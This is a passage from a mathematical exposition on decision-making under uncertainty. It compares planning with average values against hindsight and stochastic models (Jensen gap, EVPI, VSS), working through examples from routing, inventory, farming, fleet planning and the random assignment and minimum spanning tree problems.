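or half the variance. The informed workshop adjusts its output by δ, and each unit of adjustment gains δ/2 on average. For a small δ, the adjustment is small and so is the gain per unit, whereas the haulier at a tie switches the whole load.

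| δ | Route B averages 11 | Route B averages 10 | Workshop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.005 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
| 4 | 1.5 | 2 | 8 |

Aldridge gives the general formula for a quadratic problem without constraints. Let the known cost be (λ/2) x·Qx, where λ is a positive number and Q is a positive definite matrix, the counterpart of a positive number for several activities. The best decision is −Q⁻¹c/λ, and substituting it into the objective gives v(c) = −c·Q⁻¹c/(2λ). Hence

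gap = tr(Q⁻¹Σ)/(2λ),

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the costs and tr denotes the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. With a single activity this is the variance divided by 2λQ. The mean costs do not appear in the formula, so here no decision is safer from hindsight than another.

De Lara and Gossner find all three patterns in a single insurance problem. A risk-averse owner can insure a valuable object against total loss. The premium is a fixed fee plus an amount proportional to the cover. The owner first puts the probability of loss at p, then learns that it is either p + ε or p − ε, with equal probability. Expected utility is linear in the probability of loss, so the value of the news, measured in utility, is a Jensen gap.

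If p is below a threshold, the owner buys no insurance, and a small enough piece of news has no value because it doesn't change that decision. At the threshold, the owner is indifferent between no cover and a substantial policy, because the fixed fee makes a very small policy not worth buying. The news makes one of these options better than the other, and its value is proportional to ε. Above the threshold, the news only changes how much cover the owner buys, and its value is proportional to ε².

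Uncertainty can also be low when there is a small chance of a large change. Suppose route B costs 6 on one day in 26 and 11.20 on the others. Its mean is 11 and its standard deviation is 1, the same as if it cost 10 or 12 with equal probability. But it is 4 cheaper than route A on one day in 26, so the gap is 0.15 instead of zero. De Lara and Gossner reach a similar result for someone who briefly watches for a rare event. If one occurrence would change the decision, the value of watching is roughly proportional to the time spent. If it would not, and the decision was not close to begin with, watching briefly adds essentially nothing.

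### A cost with a uniform distribution

In Aldridge's example with a single activity, a contractor can accept any fraction x of a job, so X is the interval [0, 1]. The cost c of the whole job is uniformly distributed between −2 and 1, where a negative cost is a profit. The best decision is x = 1 if c is negative and x = 0 if c is positive, so v(c) = min(c, 0).

The mean cost is −½, so the average-cost decision is to accept the whole job, and v(μ) = −½. The density of c is 1/3, which gives

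E[v(c)] = ∫ c/3 dc from −2 to 0 = −2/3.

The gap is −1/2 + 2/3 = 1/6. The expected regret is also 1/6, because the contractor regrets accepting only when c is positive, which happens one third of the time, and the average loss in those cases is 1/2.

Now suppose the cost has the same mean, but each deviation from it is only a fraction s of its original size. The highest possible cost is then −½ + 3s/2. Up to s = 1/3, a threshold that Aldridge calls the decision-stability margin, this is not positive and the gap is zero. For larger s,

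gap = (3s − 1)²/(24s),

which equals 1/6 at s = 1. Just above the threshold, the gap grows with the square of the excess, because both the chance of a positive cost and its average size start from zero. For route B the gap grew linearly from its threshold because half of the scenarios crossed the boundary at once.

### A yes-or-no choice with a normal cost

Suppose a planner must accept or reject a project whose cost c has a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Rejecting it costs nothing. Let D = |μ|/σ, the distance between the mean and the point of indifference, measured in standard deviations.

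Take μ ≥ 0 first, so that the average-cost decision is to reject. Write c = μ + σZ, where Z has a standard normal distribution, with density φ and cumulative probability Φ. The planner regrets rejecting the project when c is negative, which means Z < −D, and the regret is then −c. Hence

gap = ∫ −(μ + σz) φ(z) dz over z < −D
= −μΦ(−D) − σ ∫ zφ(z) dz over z < −D.

The derivative of φ(z) is −zφ(z), so the last integral equals −φ(D). Since μ = Dσ,

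gap = σ[φ(D) − D·Φ(−D)].

If μ is negative, the planner accepts the project and regrets it when c is positive. By symmetry, the formula is the same.

| D | Chance that x(μ) is wrong | Average loss when wrong | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.798σ | 0.399σ |
| 1 | 15.9% | 0.525σ | 0.083σ |
| 2 | 2.3% | 0.373σ | 0.0085σ |

The gap is the product of the two middle columns. Both fall as D rises, so moving the mean from the point of indifference to two standard deviations away reduces the gap by a factor of 47. The gap never reaches zero, because a normal cost always has some chance of changing sign.

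Bickel derives the same formula for a payoff and credits Schlaifer (1959) with the original solution. For Bickel's oil well, D is 0.5 and the formula gives the $3.96 million already quoted.

The formula also covers a choice between two uncertain costs if their difference has a normal distribution, where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of that difference. If route A costs 10 and route B has a normal cost with mean 11 and standard deviation 5, then D is 0.2 and the gap is 1.53. The original two-scenario version has the same mean and standard deviation but a gap of 2.

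### Why information is worth most at indifference

Suppose the planner rejects a project with a positive average cost, and the cost then rises by one cent in every scenario. The uninformed planner still rejects it and pays nothing. The value of information falls because the informed planner, who still accepts the project whenever its cost is negative, now gains one cent less each time.

If the average cost is negative, the uninformed planner accepts the project. Raising every possible cost by one cent then always costs this planner a cent, but costs the informed planner a cent only when the project is worth accepting. So the value of information rises until the average cost reaches zero. It falls after that. Bickel attributes this result for perfect information to Mehrez and Stulman (1982). The result holds for any cost distribution that shifts without changing shape.

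For the contractor's job, the gap is 0.375 when costs range from −1.5 to 1.5, 0.167 when they range from −2 to 1, and zero when they range from −3 to 0. The spread is the same in all three cases. Information is worth most when the planner is indifferent between the two options, even though without it both have the same expected cost.

The comparison applies only when the distribution keeps the same shape. A project with D = 1 and a standard deviation of 10 has a gap of 0.83, about twice the gap of a project at the point of indifference with a standard deviation of 1.

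Resolving a large uncertainty can also be worth nothing. Suppose route B costs 10 on nine days out of ten and 20 on the tenth. Its mean is 11 and its standard deviation is 3, but it never costs less than route A, so a forecast has no value. The version of route B that costs 6 on one day in 26 has a standard deviation of only 1, yet a forecast is worth 0.15 a trip. A planner who used standard deviation to choose which version to investigate would therefore choose the one where a forecast has no value.

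Bickel cites a 1974 result by Gould that greater uncertainty does not necessarily make information more valuable. With linear costs, whether this holds depends on what "greater uncertainty" means. Adding noise that averages zero at every level of the original costs never reduces the gap, because Jensen's inequality applies to the added noise as well. A higher standard deviation alone does not guarantee this, because the extra variation may lie on the side where the decision would not change.

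## Uncertain constraints and decisions taken later

With a linear objective and a fixed feasible set, the average-cost decision is the best decision a planner can make in advance, and the Jensen gap equals the EVPI. Both results can fail when uncertain quantities such as demand, stock or crop yields enter the constraints. They can also fail when only the costs are uncertain but the planner can leave some decisions until later. The gap and the EVPI then usually differ, and the VSS may be positive.

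In a two-stage problem, the planner chooses x, observes the uncertain data ξ, and then chooses the recourse y. Let C(x, ξ) be the total cost if the planner picks the cheapest available y. The four values become

EV = min C(x, E[ξ]) over x,
WS = E[ min C(x, ξ) over x ],
RP = min E[C(x, ξ)] over x,
EEV = E[C(x̄, ξ)],

where x̄ is the first-stage decision that solves the expected-value problem. In every such problem WS ≤ RP ≤ EEV, since neither the EVPI nor the VSS can be negative. Where EV falls in this order depends on which data are random.

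### Random demand and supply

Suppose the planner must satisfy linear constraints Ax + By = b at a total cost of c·x + f·y. The right-hand side b contains quantities such as demand and stock. The matrix A describes how the first-stage activities contribute to each constraint, and the recourse matrix B does the same for the later ones. Let b be random and everything else fixed. The lowest cost for a known b is

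v(b) = min { c·x + f·y : Ax + By = b, x ≥ 0, y ≥ 0 }.

This function is convex. To see why, take two right-hand sides b₁ and b₂ and a cheapest plan for each. Mixing the two plans in proportions λ and 1 − λ gives a plan that satisfies the constraints for λb₁ + (1 − λ)b₂ and costs λv(b₁) + (1 − λ)v(b₂). The cheapest plan for the mixed right-hand side costs no more than that. Jensen's inequality then gives v(E[b]) ≤ E[v(b)], which means EV ≤ WS, so

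EV ≤ WS ≤ RP ≤ EEV.

Madansky set out these inequalities and credited Vajda with an earlier proof that EV ≤ WS. The distance between the two ends of the chain splits into three parts:

EEV − EV = (WS − EV) + (RP − WS) + (EEV − RP) = Jensen gap + EVPI + VSS.

None of the parts is negative, so the EVPI and the VSS are each at most EEV − EV. This bound takes fairly little computation. EV requires solving one deterministic problem, and EEV requires solving one small recourse problem per scenario with x̄ held fixed. If the two values are close, neither a forecast nor a stochastic model can save much. If x̄ leaves no feasible recourse in some scenario, EEV is infinite and the bound gives no information.

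The convexity proof takes weighted averages of decisions as well as data, so it fails when decisions must be whole numbers. Suppose a haulier must book lorries in advance at a cost of 1 each, and there will be either one full load or none, with equal probability. The average demand is half a load, which still requires one lorry, so EV, RP and EEV are all 1. A haulier who knew the demand before booking would pay ½ on average. The EVPI is therefore ½, even though EEV − EV is zero.

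### The factory and its stock limit

Madansky's factory ships at $1 an item before it knows the demand, which is uniform between 70 and 120, and any shortfall costs $2 an item. It has only 100 items in stock. If it ships x items, with x between 70 and 120, the expected shortfall is

∫ (d − x)/50 dd from x to 120 = (120 − x)²/100.

The expected cost is therefore x + (120 − x)²/50, which reaches its minimum of $107.50 at x = 95. Average demand is also 95, so a factory that plans for the average ships the same number. RP and EEV are both $107.50, and EV is $95.

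Madansky's WS of 95 is right only if the factory never runs out of stock. A formula later in the same paper respects the limit of 100 items: the cost of meeting a known demand d is d up to 100, and 2d − 100 above that, because the outlet must buy the last d − 100 items at the higher price. With the limit enforced,

WS = 95 + ∫ (d − 100)/50 dd from 100 to 120 = 95 + 4 = 99.

The EVPI is then 8.5 instead of 12.5, and the gap is 4 instead of zero. Advance notice of high demand is worth less to a factory that cannot ship enough to meet it.

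Without the stock limit, the gap is zero while the EVPI is 12.5. The optimal value is then v(d) = d, a straight line, so the optimal cost at average demand equals the average optimal cost. But the best shipment depends on demand, and the factory has to choose a shipment before it knows demand. In a single-stage problem with random costs, a straight-line v means that one decision is optimal throughout and information is worthless, but this does not follow when demand is random.

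The VSS is zero here because the demand distribution is symmetric. Shipping one more item costs $1 and saves $2 if demand turns out to exceed the shipment, so the factory should keep adding items until the chance of a shortfall is one half. This happens at the median demand, which is also the mean for a symmetric distribution. If the outlet had to pay $4 for each missing item, the factory would want to ship 107.5 items but has only 100, so it would ship them all. Under the plan based on average demand, it would still ship 95.

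| | Unlimited stock, shortfall at $2 | 100 items, shortfall at $2 | 100 items, shortfall at $4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EV | 95 | 95 | 95 |
| WS | 95 | 99 | 107 |
| RP | 107.5 | 107.5 | 116 |
| EEV | 107.5 | 107.5 | 120 |
| Jensen gap | 0 | 4 | 12 |
| EVPI | 12.5 | 8.5 | 9 |
| VSS | 0 | 0 | 4 |

Madansky also gave a general condition under which planning for the average loses nothing. C(x, b) must be the sum of a part that is linear in b for each x and a part that does not depend on x. This extends earlier work by Simon and Theil on "certainty equivalents". The cost (x − d)², for example, meets the condition because it equals (x² − 2xd) + d². The best advance decision is then the mean demand, and the VSS is zero, but the EVPI equals the variance of demand. The factory does not meet the condition, although Madansky believed it did. Its cost bends where demand equals the shipment, and the VSS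 is positive in the column with a $4 shortfall price.

### Worthless information, valuable model

With a shortfall price of $2, the factory is like the haulier choosing between two routes, in that information has value but a stochastic model has none. When demand is random, a stochastic model can also have value while information has none.

Suppose a firm's plant has capacity to supply exactly 1 unit. Demand is 0 or 2 with equal probability, and each unit of mismatch between supply and demand costs 2. The firm can sign a flexible contract that absorbs the mismatch for a fee of 1, paid in advance. At the average demand of 1 there is no mismatch, so the optimal decision in the expected-value problem is not to sign, and EV is zero. Actual demand, however, always differs from supply by one unit. Without the contract the firm pays 2 whatever the demand, so EEV is 2. With the contract it pays 1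 in either case, so RP and WS are both 1. The EVPI is therefore zero and the VSS is 1. These values would not change if the firm could buy part of the contract to absorb part of the mismatch.

A forecast of demand has no value to this firm because it should sign the contract either way. The contract is worth its fee when demand is below ½ or above 1½, but not in between, where the mean falls. Averaging the demand removes the mismatch that the contract is meant to address. With random costs and a single decision, however, a decision that is optimal in every scenario is also optimal at the mean, because the costs for which it is optimal form a convex set.

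Birge and Louveaux describe one case where the EVPI is zero and the VSS is positive, and another where the VSS is zero and the EVPI is positive. Neither value therefore bounds the other. In particular, a low EVPI does not justify planning with averages.

### Random yields

In the farm problem, the uncertain yields multiply the acres planted, so the matrix A is random, not the right-hand side b. The EVPI of $7,016, the VSS of $1,150 and the Jensen gap of $3,194 add up to EEV − EV, which is $11,360.

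In *Stochastic Programming Modeling*, Linderoth (2003) calculates what the plan based on average yields earns in each kind of year. The stochastic plan's profits can be calculated from the prices and acreages in Birge and Louveaux.

| Yields | Plan made with hindsight | Stochastic plan | Plan for average yields |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% above average | $167,667 | $167,000 | $148,000 |
| Average | $118,600 | $109,350 | $118,600 |
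| 20% below average | $59,950 | $48,820 | $55,120 |
| Mean | $115,406 | $108,390 | $107,240 |

The stochastic plan earns $19,000 more than the average-based plan in a good year, because its smaller beet crop does not exceed the sales quota. It earns $9,250 less in an average year and $6,300 less in a poor one, so it is not a cautious plan. With hindsight, the farmer would fill the quota exactly by planting 250 acres of beet in a good year, 300 in an average year and 375 in a poor one. A perfect forecast of yields would be worth about six times as much as the gain from using the stochastic plan instead of the average-based one.

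For the farm, EV is below WS, as it would be with random demand. A yield 20% above average raises the best attainable profit by $49,067, while a yield 20% below average reduces it by $58,650, so the average of the best profits is lower than the best profit at average yields.

EV ≤ WS can fail when yields are random, although Madansky asserted that it still holds when A and b are both random. Suppose a farmer has one acre and a choice of two crops. In wet years one crop yields 2 tons and the other nothing, in dry years the reverse, and a ton sells for 1. At average yields of 1 ton, the acre earns 1 whichever crop the farmer plants. A farmer who knows the weather before planting earns 2. Written as costs, EV is −1 and WS is −2, so EV > WS. The yields appear in the constraints, but when everything sells at one fixed price they have the same effect as random prices.

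Either EV or WS can also be the larger when costs and demands are both random. In the earlier fuel example, the high price comes with the high consumption, and the average bill is 25, above the 22.5 calculated from averages. If the high price comes with the low consumption, the average bill is 20, below 22.5. There is no decision to make, so the EVPI is zero in both cases, and neither the sign nor the size of EV − WS indicates the value of information.

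### Random costs and a later decision

Suppose now that the constraints are fixed, and that the only random data are costs q that the planner learns before choosing y. For a given x, the planner picks the cheapest y from a fixed set. C(x, q) is therefore the lowest of several linear functions of q, which makes it concave in q, just as v is concave in a single-stage problem. By Jensen's inequality, E[C(x, q)] ≤ C(x, E[q]) for every x. When x is the average-based decision x̄, the left-hand side is EEV and the right-hand side is EV. Hence

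WS ≤ RP ≤ EEV ≤ EV.

EV has moved from the bottom of the order to the top. This argument averages only the costs and never mixes decisions, so it also covers whole-number decisions in both stages. The Jensen gap is now EV − WS, and it splits differently:

Jensen gap = EVPI + VSS + (EV − EEV).

The last term is the average amount that a planner who follows x̄ saves by adapting later decisions to the actual costs. The expected-value problem omits this saving because in it the planner chooses x and y together for a single set of costs.

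Suppose a buyer will need one unit of a material next month, when the market price will be 4 or 16 with equal probability. A fallback supplier will sell the unit for 14, or for 10 if the buyer pays a fee of 1 now. The buyer chooses where to buy once the market price is known.

| Decision now | Market price 4 | Market price 16 | Average cost | Cost at the mean price of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fee | 4 | 14 | 9 | 10 |
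| Fee of 1 | 5 | 11 | 8 | 11 |

At the mean price the fee is not worth paying, so the solution to the expected-value problem is not to pay it, and EV is 10. When the price is random, not paying costs 9 on average, which is EEV, and paying costs 8 on average, which is RP. A buyer who knew the market price before deciding about the fee would pay it only when the price was going to be 16. The buyer's average cost would then be ½·4 + ½·11 = 7.5, which is WS. The gap, EV − WS, is 2.5. The EVPI accounts for 0.5 of it, the VSS for 1, and the saving from choosing the supplier later for the remaining 1.

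If the buyer also had to choose the supplier now, the problem would have a single stage. The market would cost 10 on average, and the fallback supplier would cost 14 without the fee and 11 with it, so RP would be 10 and the EVPI would be 2.5, the whole Jensen gap. In any problem of this kind, the gap is the value of perfect information to a planner who must commit to everything in advance. When some decisions can wait, the planner already receives part of that information in time to use it, and a forecast can add only the rest. For the buyer, being able to wait is worth 2, which leaves 0.5 for the forecast, so pricing the forecast at the Jensen gap would overstate its value fivefold.

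### Why the average-cost plan is robust

The concavity of C(x, q) also gives the average-based decision a guarantee. *The Value of Stochastic Modeling in Two-Stage Stochastic Programs* (Delage, Arroyo and Ye, 2013) shows that if a risk-neutral planner knows the mean of the uncertain costs but has only an upper limit on their covariance, the average-based decision gives the best worst-case expected result over all distributions that fit this information.

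For any distribution of the costs with mean μ, the expected cost of a decision x is at most C(x, μ). It equals C(x, μ) when the costs always equal μ, which an upper limit on the covariance allows. So C(x, μ) is the worst expected cost of x, and x̄ is the decision that minimises it. The buyer who knows only that the market price averages 10 can be sure of an expected cost of at most 10 without the fee and at most 11 with it.

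This robustness is limited. The worst case is one in which costs are constant, so the guarantee is of little interest to a planner who knows that they vary. The buyer who knows that the price will be 4 or 16 would lose 1 on average by relying on it. The guarantee also fails when demand is random, because variation in demand raises the expected cost of a plan. EV is then an optimistic forecast of that cost instead of an upper bound.

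The planner estimates the mean from data, and the estimate may be wrong. Delage and colleagues suggest choosing x to minimise the highest value of C(x, μ) over a range of means μ close to the estimate, with the range narrowing as observations accumulate. With a chosen level of confidence, the decision's expected cost is no higher than this minimised value.

They also ask how much a planner could gain by replacing the average-based decision with the solution of a full stochastic model. Building such a model takes data, expert advice and assumptions about probabilities, so the planner would like to know beforehand whether it is worth the effort. They measure the potential gain by the largest VSS that any distribution consistent with the available information could produce. Calculating this exactly is NP-hard, so no efficient method is known for the general case, and they calculate an upper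 bound instead.

In *The Value of Stochastic Modeling in Two-Stage Stochastic Programs with Cost Uncertainty*, Delage, Arroyo and Ye (2014) apply their analysis to the composition of an airline's fleet. Airlines sign fleet contracts 10 to 20 years ahead, often on the basis of a single scenario, and later decide which aircraft to assign to each flight and which to rent or lease out. The uncertain flight profits, rental costs and lease revenues all appear in the objective. The smallest of the three test cases has 3 types of aircraft and 84 flights, and the largest has 13 types and 535 flights, with standard deviations of up to 58% of a flight's mean profit. The fleet chosen using average values falls short of the best possible expected profit by at most 6%, 1% and 7% in the three cases. Delage, Arroyo and Ye use these limits to argue against developing more sophisticated models.

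The argument is strongest for the fleet with the 1% limit. With a limit of 7%, the true loss may be much smaller, but modelling could still be worthwhile, since a few per cent of an airline's profits could pay for a great deal of it. The result also depends on keeping the uncertainty in the objective. If uncertain passenger numbers entered as constraints on the later decisions, the guarantee for the average-based fleet would no longer hold.

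### What a poor average-based plan can still teach

When demand is uncertain, the average-based plan can be poor, yet it may be the only plan the planner can calculate, because stochastic programmes with whole-number decisions are often too large to solve. Maggioni and Wallace therefore examine whether the average-based plan picks the wrong activities or picks the right ones in the wrong amounts.

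They test this by solving the stochastic programme again with an extra restriction. In the skeleton test, every first-stage activity that the average-based plan leaves at zero must stay at zero, but the amounts of the others may change. In the upgrade test, the new plan must include at least as much of each activity as the average-based plan does. The loss in each test is the resulting expected cost minus RP. The average-based plan satisfies both restrictions, so neither loss can exceed the VSS.

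One of their examples comes from Italy's largest cement producer, which supplies clinker, the raw material of cement, to a warehouse in Catania from four plants. The company must book vehicles before it knows the demand or how much each plant can produce. It can cancel bookings for a fee, and it buys any missing clinker elsewhere at a higher price. Under the plan for average conditions, the company books 736 vehicles from the two plants with the cheapest transport. This plan is predicted to cost €294,898 but costs €495,788 on average. Under the stochastic plan, the company books 1,080 vehicles from three plants, at a cost of about €438,300.

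If the company books only from the two plants in the average-based plan but chooses new vehicle numbers for them, it recovers more than half of the difference. If it treats the average-based bookings as a minimum and adds to them, it recovers all of the difference, because the stochastic plan books at least as many vehicles from every plant as the average-based plan does.

In Higle and Wallace's furniture example, by contrast, the average-based plan includes the right products but too many of each. It makes 150 desks and 125 tables, with a predicted profit of 4,165 and a true expected profit of 865. The stochastic plan makes 50 desks and 110 tables, with an expected profit of 1,142. Neither plan makes chairs. Using the average-based quantities as minimums gains nothing, because they are already too high.

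In a power-generation example, the plan based on average demand shuts down the generators it does not need at that level, so the operator must pay to restart them when demand is high. A planner who kept those generators off would repeat the mistake, but one who kept the other generators running and considered adding more would find the best plan.

| Example | VSS | Loss with the same activities | Loss with at least the same amounts |
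|---|---|---|---|
| Clinker transport | about 57,500 | about 23,900 | 0 |
| Furniture | 277 | 0 | 277 |
| Power generation | 12,400 | 12,400 | 0 |

In another example, a wireless network searches for a moving device by sending a request across a circular zone, and enlarges the circle if the device is outside it. The circle chosen by planning for the average has a cost of 9.31, against 8.52 for the best circle. Keeping its centre and choosing a new radius lowers the cost to 8.77, while keeping its radius and choosing a new centre lowers it only to 9.03. Planning for the average therefore puts the circle in roughly the right place but makes it too small.

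The tests require a solution of the stochastic programme, which the planner lacks in the cases that matter most. Maggioni and Wallace suggest running the tests on small instances and applying the results to large ones, but they acknowledge that this is a heuristic, since changing a single number can greatly alter the VSS. The examples also conflict, since treating the average-based plan as a minimum is ideal for clinker but useless for furniture. A planner therefore has to run the tests on the problem in hand.

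Maggioni and Wallace also list EEV − EV as an upper bound on the VSS. This bound holds for linear programmes with random demand, but not when only costs are random. For the buyer with the fallback supplier, the EEV is 9 and the EV is 10, so EEV − EV is −1, while the VSS is 1.

### Negative values of information

So far, perfect information has never had a negative value, because the planner could always ignore it. Blau (1974), in *Stochastic Programming and Decision Analysis*, constructed an example with a chance constraint in which its value is negative. A chance constraint requires the planner to satisfy some condition with at least a given probability but sets no penalty for failing to satisfy it. Sample information, such as an imperfect survey, also has a negative value in the example, but one closer to zero.

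For example, suppose a shop must meet its demand with a probability of at least 90%, and stock costs 1 a unit. Demand is 1 unit with probability 0.9 and 10 units with probability 0.1. Without a forecast, the shop stocks 1 unit, which is enough 90% of the time, and pays 1. Now suppose the shop receives a perfect forecast and must meet the 90% requirement given that forecast. When the forecast is 10 units, any smaller stock is certain to fall short, so the shop must stock all 10. Its average cost rises to 0.9·1 + 0.1·10 = 1.9, and the EVPI is −0.9.

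Suppose instead that the forecast gives a warning on half of the high-demand days and no false alarms. Without a warning, the chance of high demand is then about 5%, so a stock of 1 unit still meets the requirement. The shop stocks 10 units only on the 5% of days with a warning, and its average cost is 1.45. This forecast is worth −0.45, which reproduces Blau's ordering.

The shop cannot ignore the forecast, because the forecast changes the constraint. Without the forecast, the shop may fail to meet demand on one day in ten. With it, the shop has to meet the 90% standard for each forecast separately, which is stricter. If the standard applied to all days together, the EVPI could not be negative. The shop could then stock 1 unit on ordinary days and nothing on high-demand days, and still meet demand 90% of the time. Its average cost would be 0.9 and the EVPI would be 0.1, but it would be using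 a perfect forecast to decide which customers to turn away.

Penalising unmet demand also removes the paradox. If each unit of unmet demand costs 2, the uninformed shop still stocks 1 unit, at an expected cost of 1 + 0.1·9·2 = 2.8. The informed shop always meets demand and pays 1.9 on average, so the EVPI is 0.9. The informed shop also supplies 0.9 more units on average than the uninformed one in the chance-constrained version, but that calculation includes only their cost.

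Blau suggested a resolution, then raised wider objections about Bayesian decision theory and classical statistics. Charnes and Cooper (1975), in *A Comment on Blau's Dilemma in "Stochastic Programming" and Bayesian Decision Analysis*, replied that Blau had only hinted at the connection between those objections and chance constraints.

The dispute continued for more than a decade. Hogan, Morris and Thompson (1981), in *Decision Problems Under Risk and Chance Constrained Programming*, compared chance constraints with recourse models and judged chance constraints seriously deficient for modelling practical decisions. *Response to "Decision Problems Under Risk and Chance Constrained Programming"* (1983) argued that this judgement rested on an incorrect analysis of a simple example.

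In 1985 Jagannathan recast a chance-constrained problem as one of maximising expected utility, in which information never has a negative value. LaValle (1987), in *Response to "Use of Sample Information in Stochastic Recourse and Chance-Constrained Programming Models"*, objected that the new problem was not equivalent to the old one and so could not refute examples such as Blau's. The shop example supports this objection. Charging 2 for each unit of unmet demand gives the forecast a positive value by replacing a rule about how often the shop may fail to meet demand with a judgement about how much each failure matters.

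## How large the gap can become

For the haulier, the gap of 2 is a fifth of the 10 that planning with averages predicts. With many alternatives, the gap can be almost as large as the prediction.

### Assigning people to tasks

In the assignment problem, a planner matches n people to n tasks, one task each, at the lowest total cost. Let the n² costs be independent exponential random variables with mean 1. Each cost then exceeds t with probability e^(−t), so small costs are more common than large ones. At the mean costs every assignment costs n, so v(μ) = n. A planner who sees the costs first pays, on average,

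WS = 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²,

which stays below π²/6, or about 1.645, however large n is. With 100 people, the average-based cost is 100, the informed planner pays 1.63, and the gap is 98.4.

The formula is easy to check for two people. There are two possible assignments, each the sum of two exponential costs, and such a sum exceeds t with probability (1 + t)e^(−t). The two assignments share no costs, so both sums exceed t with probability (1 + t)²e^(−2t). Integrating this over t gives the average of the smaller sum, which is 1.25, or 1 + 1/4.

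The informed planner's total cost is so low because each person has many tasks to choose from. The lowest of n such costs exceeds t only if all of them do, which has probability e^(−nt), so its mean is 1/n. If everyone could take their own lowest-cost task, the total would average 1, but some people have the same lowest-cost task and can't all take it.

The probability that a task is nobody's lowest-cost option is (1 − 1/n)^n, or about 1/e. Whoever takes such a task incurs a cost above their own minimum. If costs are exponential with mean 1, this excess has the same distribution, so the smallest excess among n people averages 1/n. Across all n tasks, the total cost therefore exceeds the sum of everyone's lowest costs by at least (1 − 1/n)^n on average. The smallest achievable average total cost is at most 1/n + 1/(n − 1) + … + 1, because people could choose in turn, with the first taking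 their lowest-cost task of the n, the next taking theirs from the remaining n − 1, and so on.

| n | Cost at the averages | Lower bound on WS | WS | Choosing in turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1.25 | 1.25 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 10 | 1.35 | 1.55 | 2.93 |
| 100 | 100 | 1.37 | 1.63 | 5.19 |

For 100 people, even the crude method of choosing in turn removes about 95% of the average-based cost, so most of the gap comes from seeing the costs rather than from optimising carefully.

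Mathematicians took about four decades to find the exact value. *A central limit theorem for the random assignment problem* (Mordant, 2026) traces the history back to Kurtzberg, who in 1962 derived upper bounds that grow with the logarithm of n. Walkup then showed that the average stays below 3, and Karp lowered this bound to 2. In 1985 the physicists Mézard and Parisi predicted a limit of π²/6 with the replica method, a non-rigorous technique from statistical physics. Aldous proved this limit in 2000, in *The zeta(2) limit in the random assignment problem*. Parisi had meanwhile conjectured the exact sum for every n. Nair, Prabhakar and Sharma proved this conjecture in 2003, as did Linusson and Wästlund independently in *A Proof of Parisi's Conjecture on the Random Assignment Problem*.

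Both proofs were complicated. *An easy proof of the ζ(2) limit in the random assignment problem* (Wästlund, 2009) gave a much shorter one. The proof adds an extra person whose costs are exponential with a very large mean, 1/λ. Let X be the lowest cost of assigning the original n people to the n tasks. Let Y be the lowest cost when one particular task is removed and one person can stay idle. The extra person should take that task if their cost for it is less than X − Y. Since this cost is exponential with rate λ, the probability that they should take it is about λE[X − Y] when λ is small.

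The same probability can be found another way. Let the planner make the cheapest possible single match, then the cheapest set of two matches, and so on. Wästlund shows that anyone who is in one of these sets is also in the next. If r of the original people are in and the newcomer is not, the newcomer joins next with probability λ/(n − r + λ). For small λ, these chances add up to λ(1/n + … + 1/2 + 1), and by symmetry each of the n tasks has an equal share. Equating the two results gives

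E[X − Y] = (1/n)(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n).

For n = 2, the average difference between X and Y is 3/4. Y is the lower of two exponential costs, which averages 1/2, so X averages 1.25, as before. For larger n, repeating this step removes one task at a time, and the differences add up to Parisi's sum.

### What makes the assignment gap so large

The limit of WS depends only on the density of the costs near zero. If the costs are uniform between 0 and 1 instead of exponential, the density at zero is still 1, so WS still tends to π²/6, although v(μ) falls to n/2. Adding 100 to every uniform cost above ½ raises v(μ) from n/2 to 50.5n but has little effect on WS when n is large, because the informed planner almost never uses those costs.

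If every cost has a substantial minimum, the gap is just as large but smaller relative to the total cost. Adding 1 to all the uniform costs adds n to the total cost of every assignment. With 100 people, the average-based cost rises from 50 to 150 and WS rises from about 1.6 to 101.6. The gap is still about 48.4, but it falls from 97% to 32% of the average-based cost.

The size of the gap depends even more on whether the costs are independent. If each cost is the sum of a random amount for the person and a random amount for the task, every assignment has the same total cost, so the gap is zero. The gap is large only when the costs of particular pairings vary separately.

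With independent costs, the average-based decision costs far more than the informed one almost every time. For exponential costs, the informed planner's total cost has a variance of about 1.77/n, so with 100 people its standard deviation is about 0.13. An assignment fixed in advance costs 100 on average, with a standard deviation of 10. Mordant proves that for uniform costs the informed planner's total cost has the same limiting variance, and that its distribution approaches a normal one.

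### Connecting points at the lowest cost

A spanning tree connects n points with n − 1 links, and a minimum spanning tree is the cheapest one. Let a link be available between every pair of points, at an independent cost that is uniform between 0 and 1. At the mean costs every tree costs (n − 1)/2. Frieze (1985), in *On the value of a random minimum spanning tree problem*, proved that WS tends to

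ζ(3) = 1 + 1/8 + 1/27 + 1/64 + …,

which is about 1.202. With 100 points, the average-based cost is 49.5 and the gap is about 48.3.

An informed planner can build the cheapest tree with Kruskal's algorithm, which considers the links in increasing order of cost and accepts each one that joins two groups not yet connected. Let κ(p) be the number of separate groups when the planner uses every link that costs at most p. The algorithm has then accepted n − κ(p) links, so the remaining κ(p) − 1 links of the tree cost more than p. Integrating this number over p gives the total cost of the tree, because a link that costs 0.3 counts for every p from 0 to 0.3. Hence

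WS = ∫ E[κ(p)] dp − 1, for p from 0 to 1.

Cooper, Frieze and colleagues (2012) rederive Frieze's limit from this formula in *On the length of a random minimum spanning tree*. A point is isolated at p with probability (1 − p)^(n−1), so isolated points contribute ∫ n(1 − p)^(n−1) dp = 1 to the integral. Pairs joined by a single link contribute about 1/8, and tree-shaped groups of k points contribute about 1/k³. Once p exceeds 1/n, there is usually one large group containing loops. It contributes about 1, which cancels the −1 in the formula. Groups with exactly one loop contribute only an amount of order 1/n.

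With 100 points, 90% of all links cost more than 0.1, but the tree needs one of them in only about 3 cases in 1,000. The chance that a given point has no link costing less than 0.1 is 0.9^99, or about 0.00003, so the chance for at least one of the 100 points is about 0.003.

Frieze's limit does not require independent costs. *Partition functions of discrete coalescents* (2014) gives a version in which the joint distribution must stay the same when any of the costs are swapped, and the sorted costs must rise evenly on average. The cheap links are then scattered at random over the pairs of points, so they rarely leave a group of points cut off. By contrast, if all the links to one remote point were expensive, the planner would have to pay for one of them even with hindsight.

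### The Gaussian width

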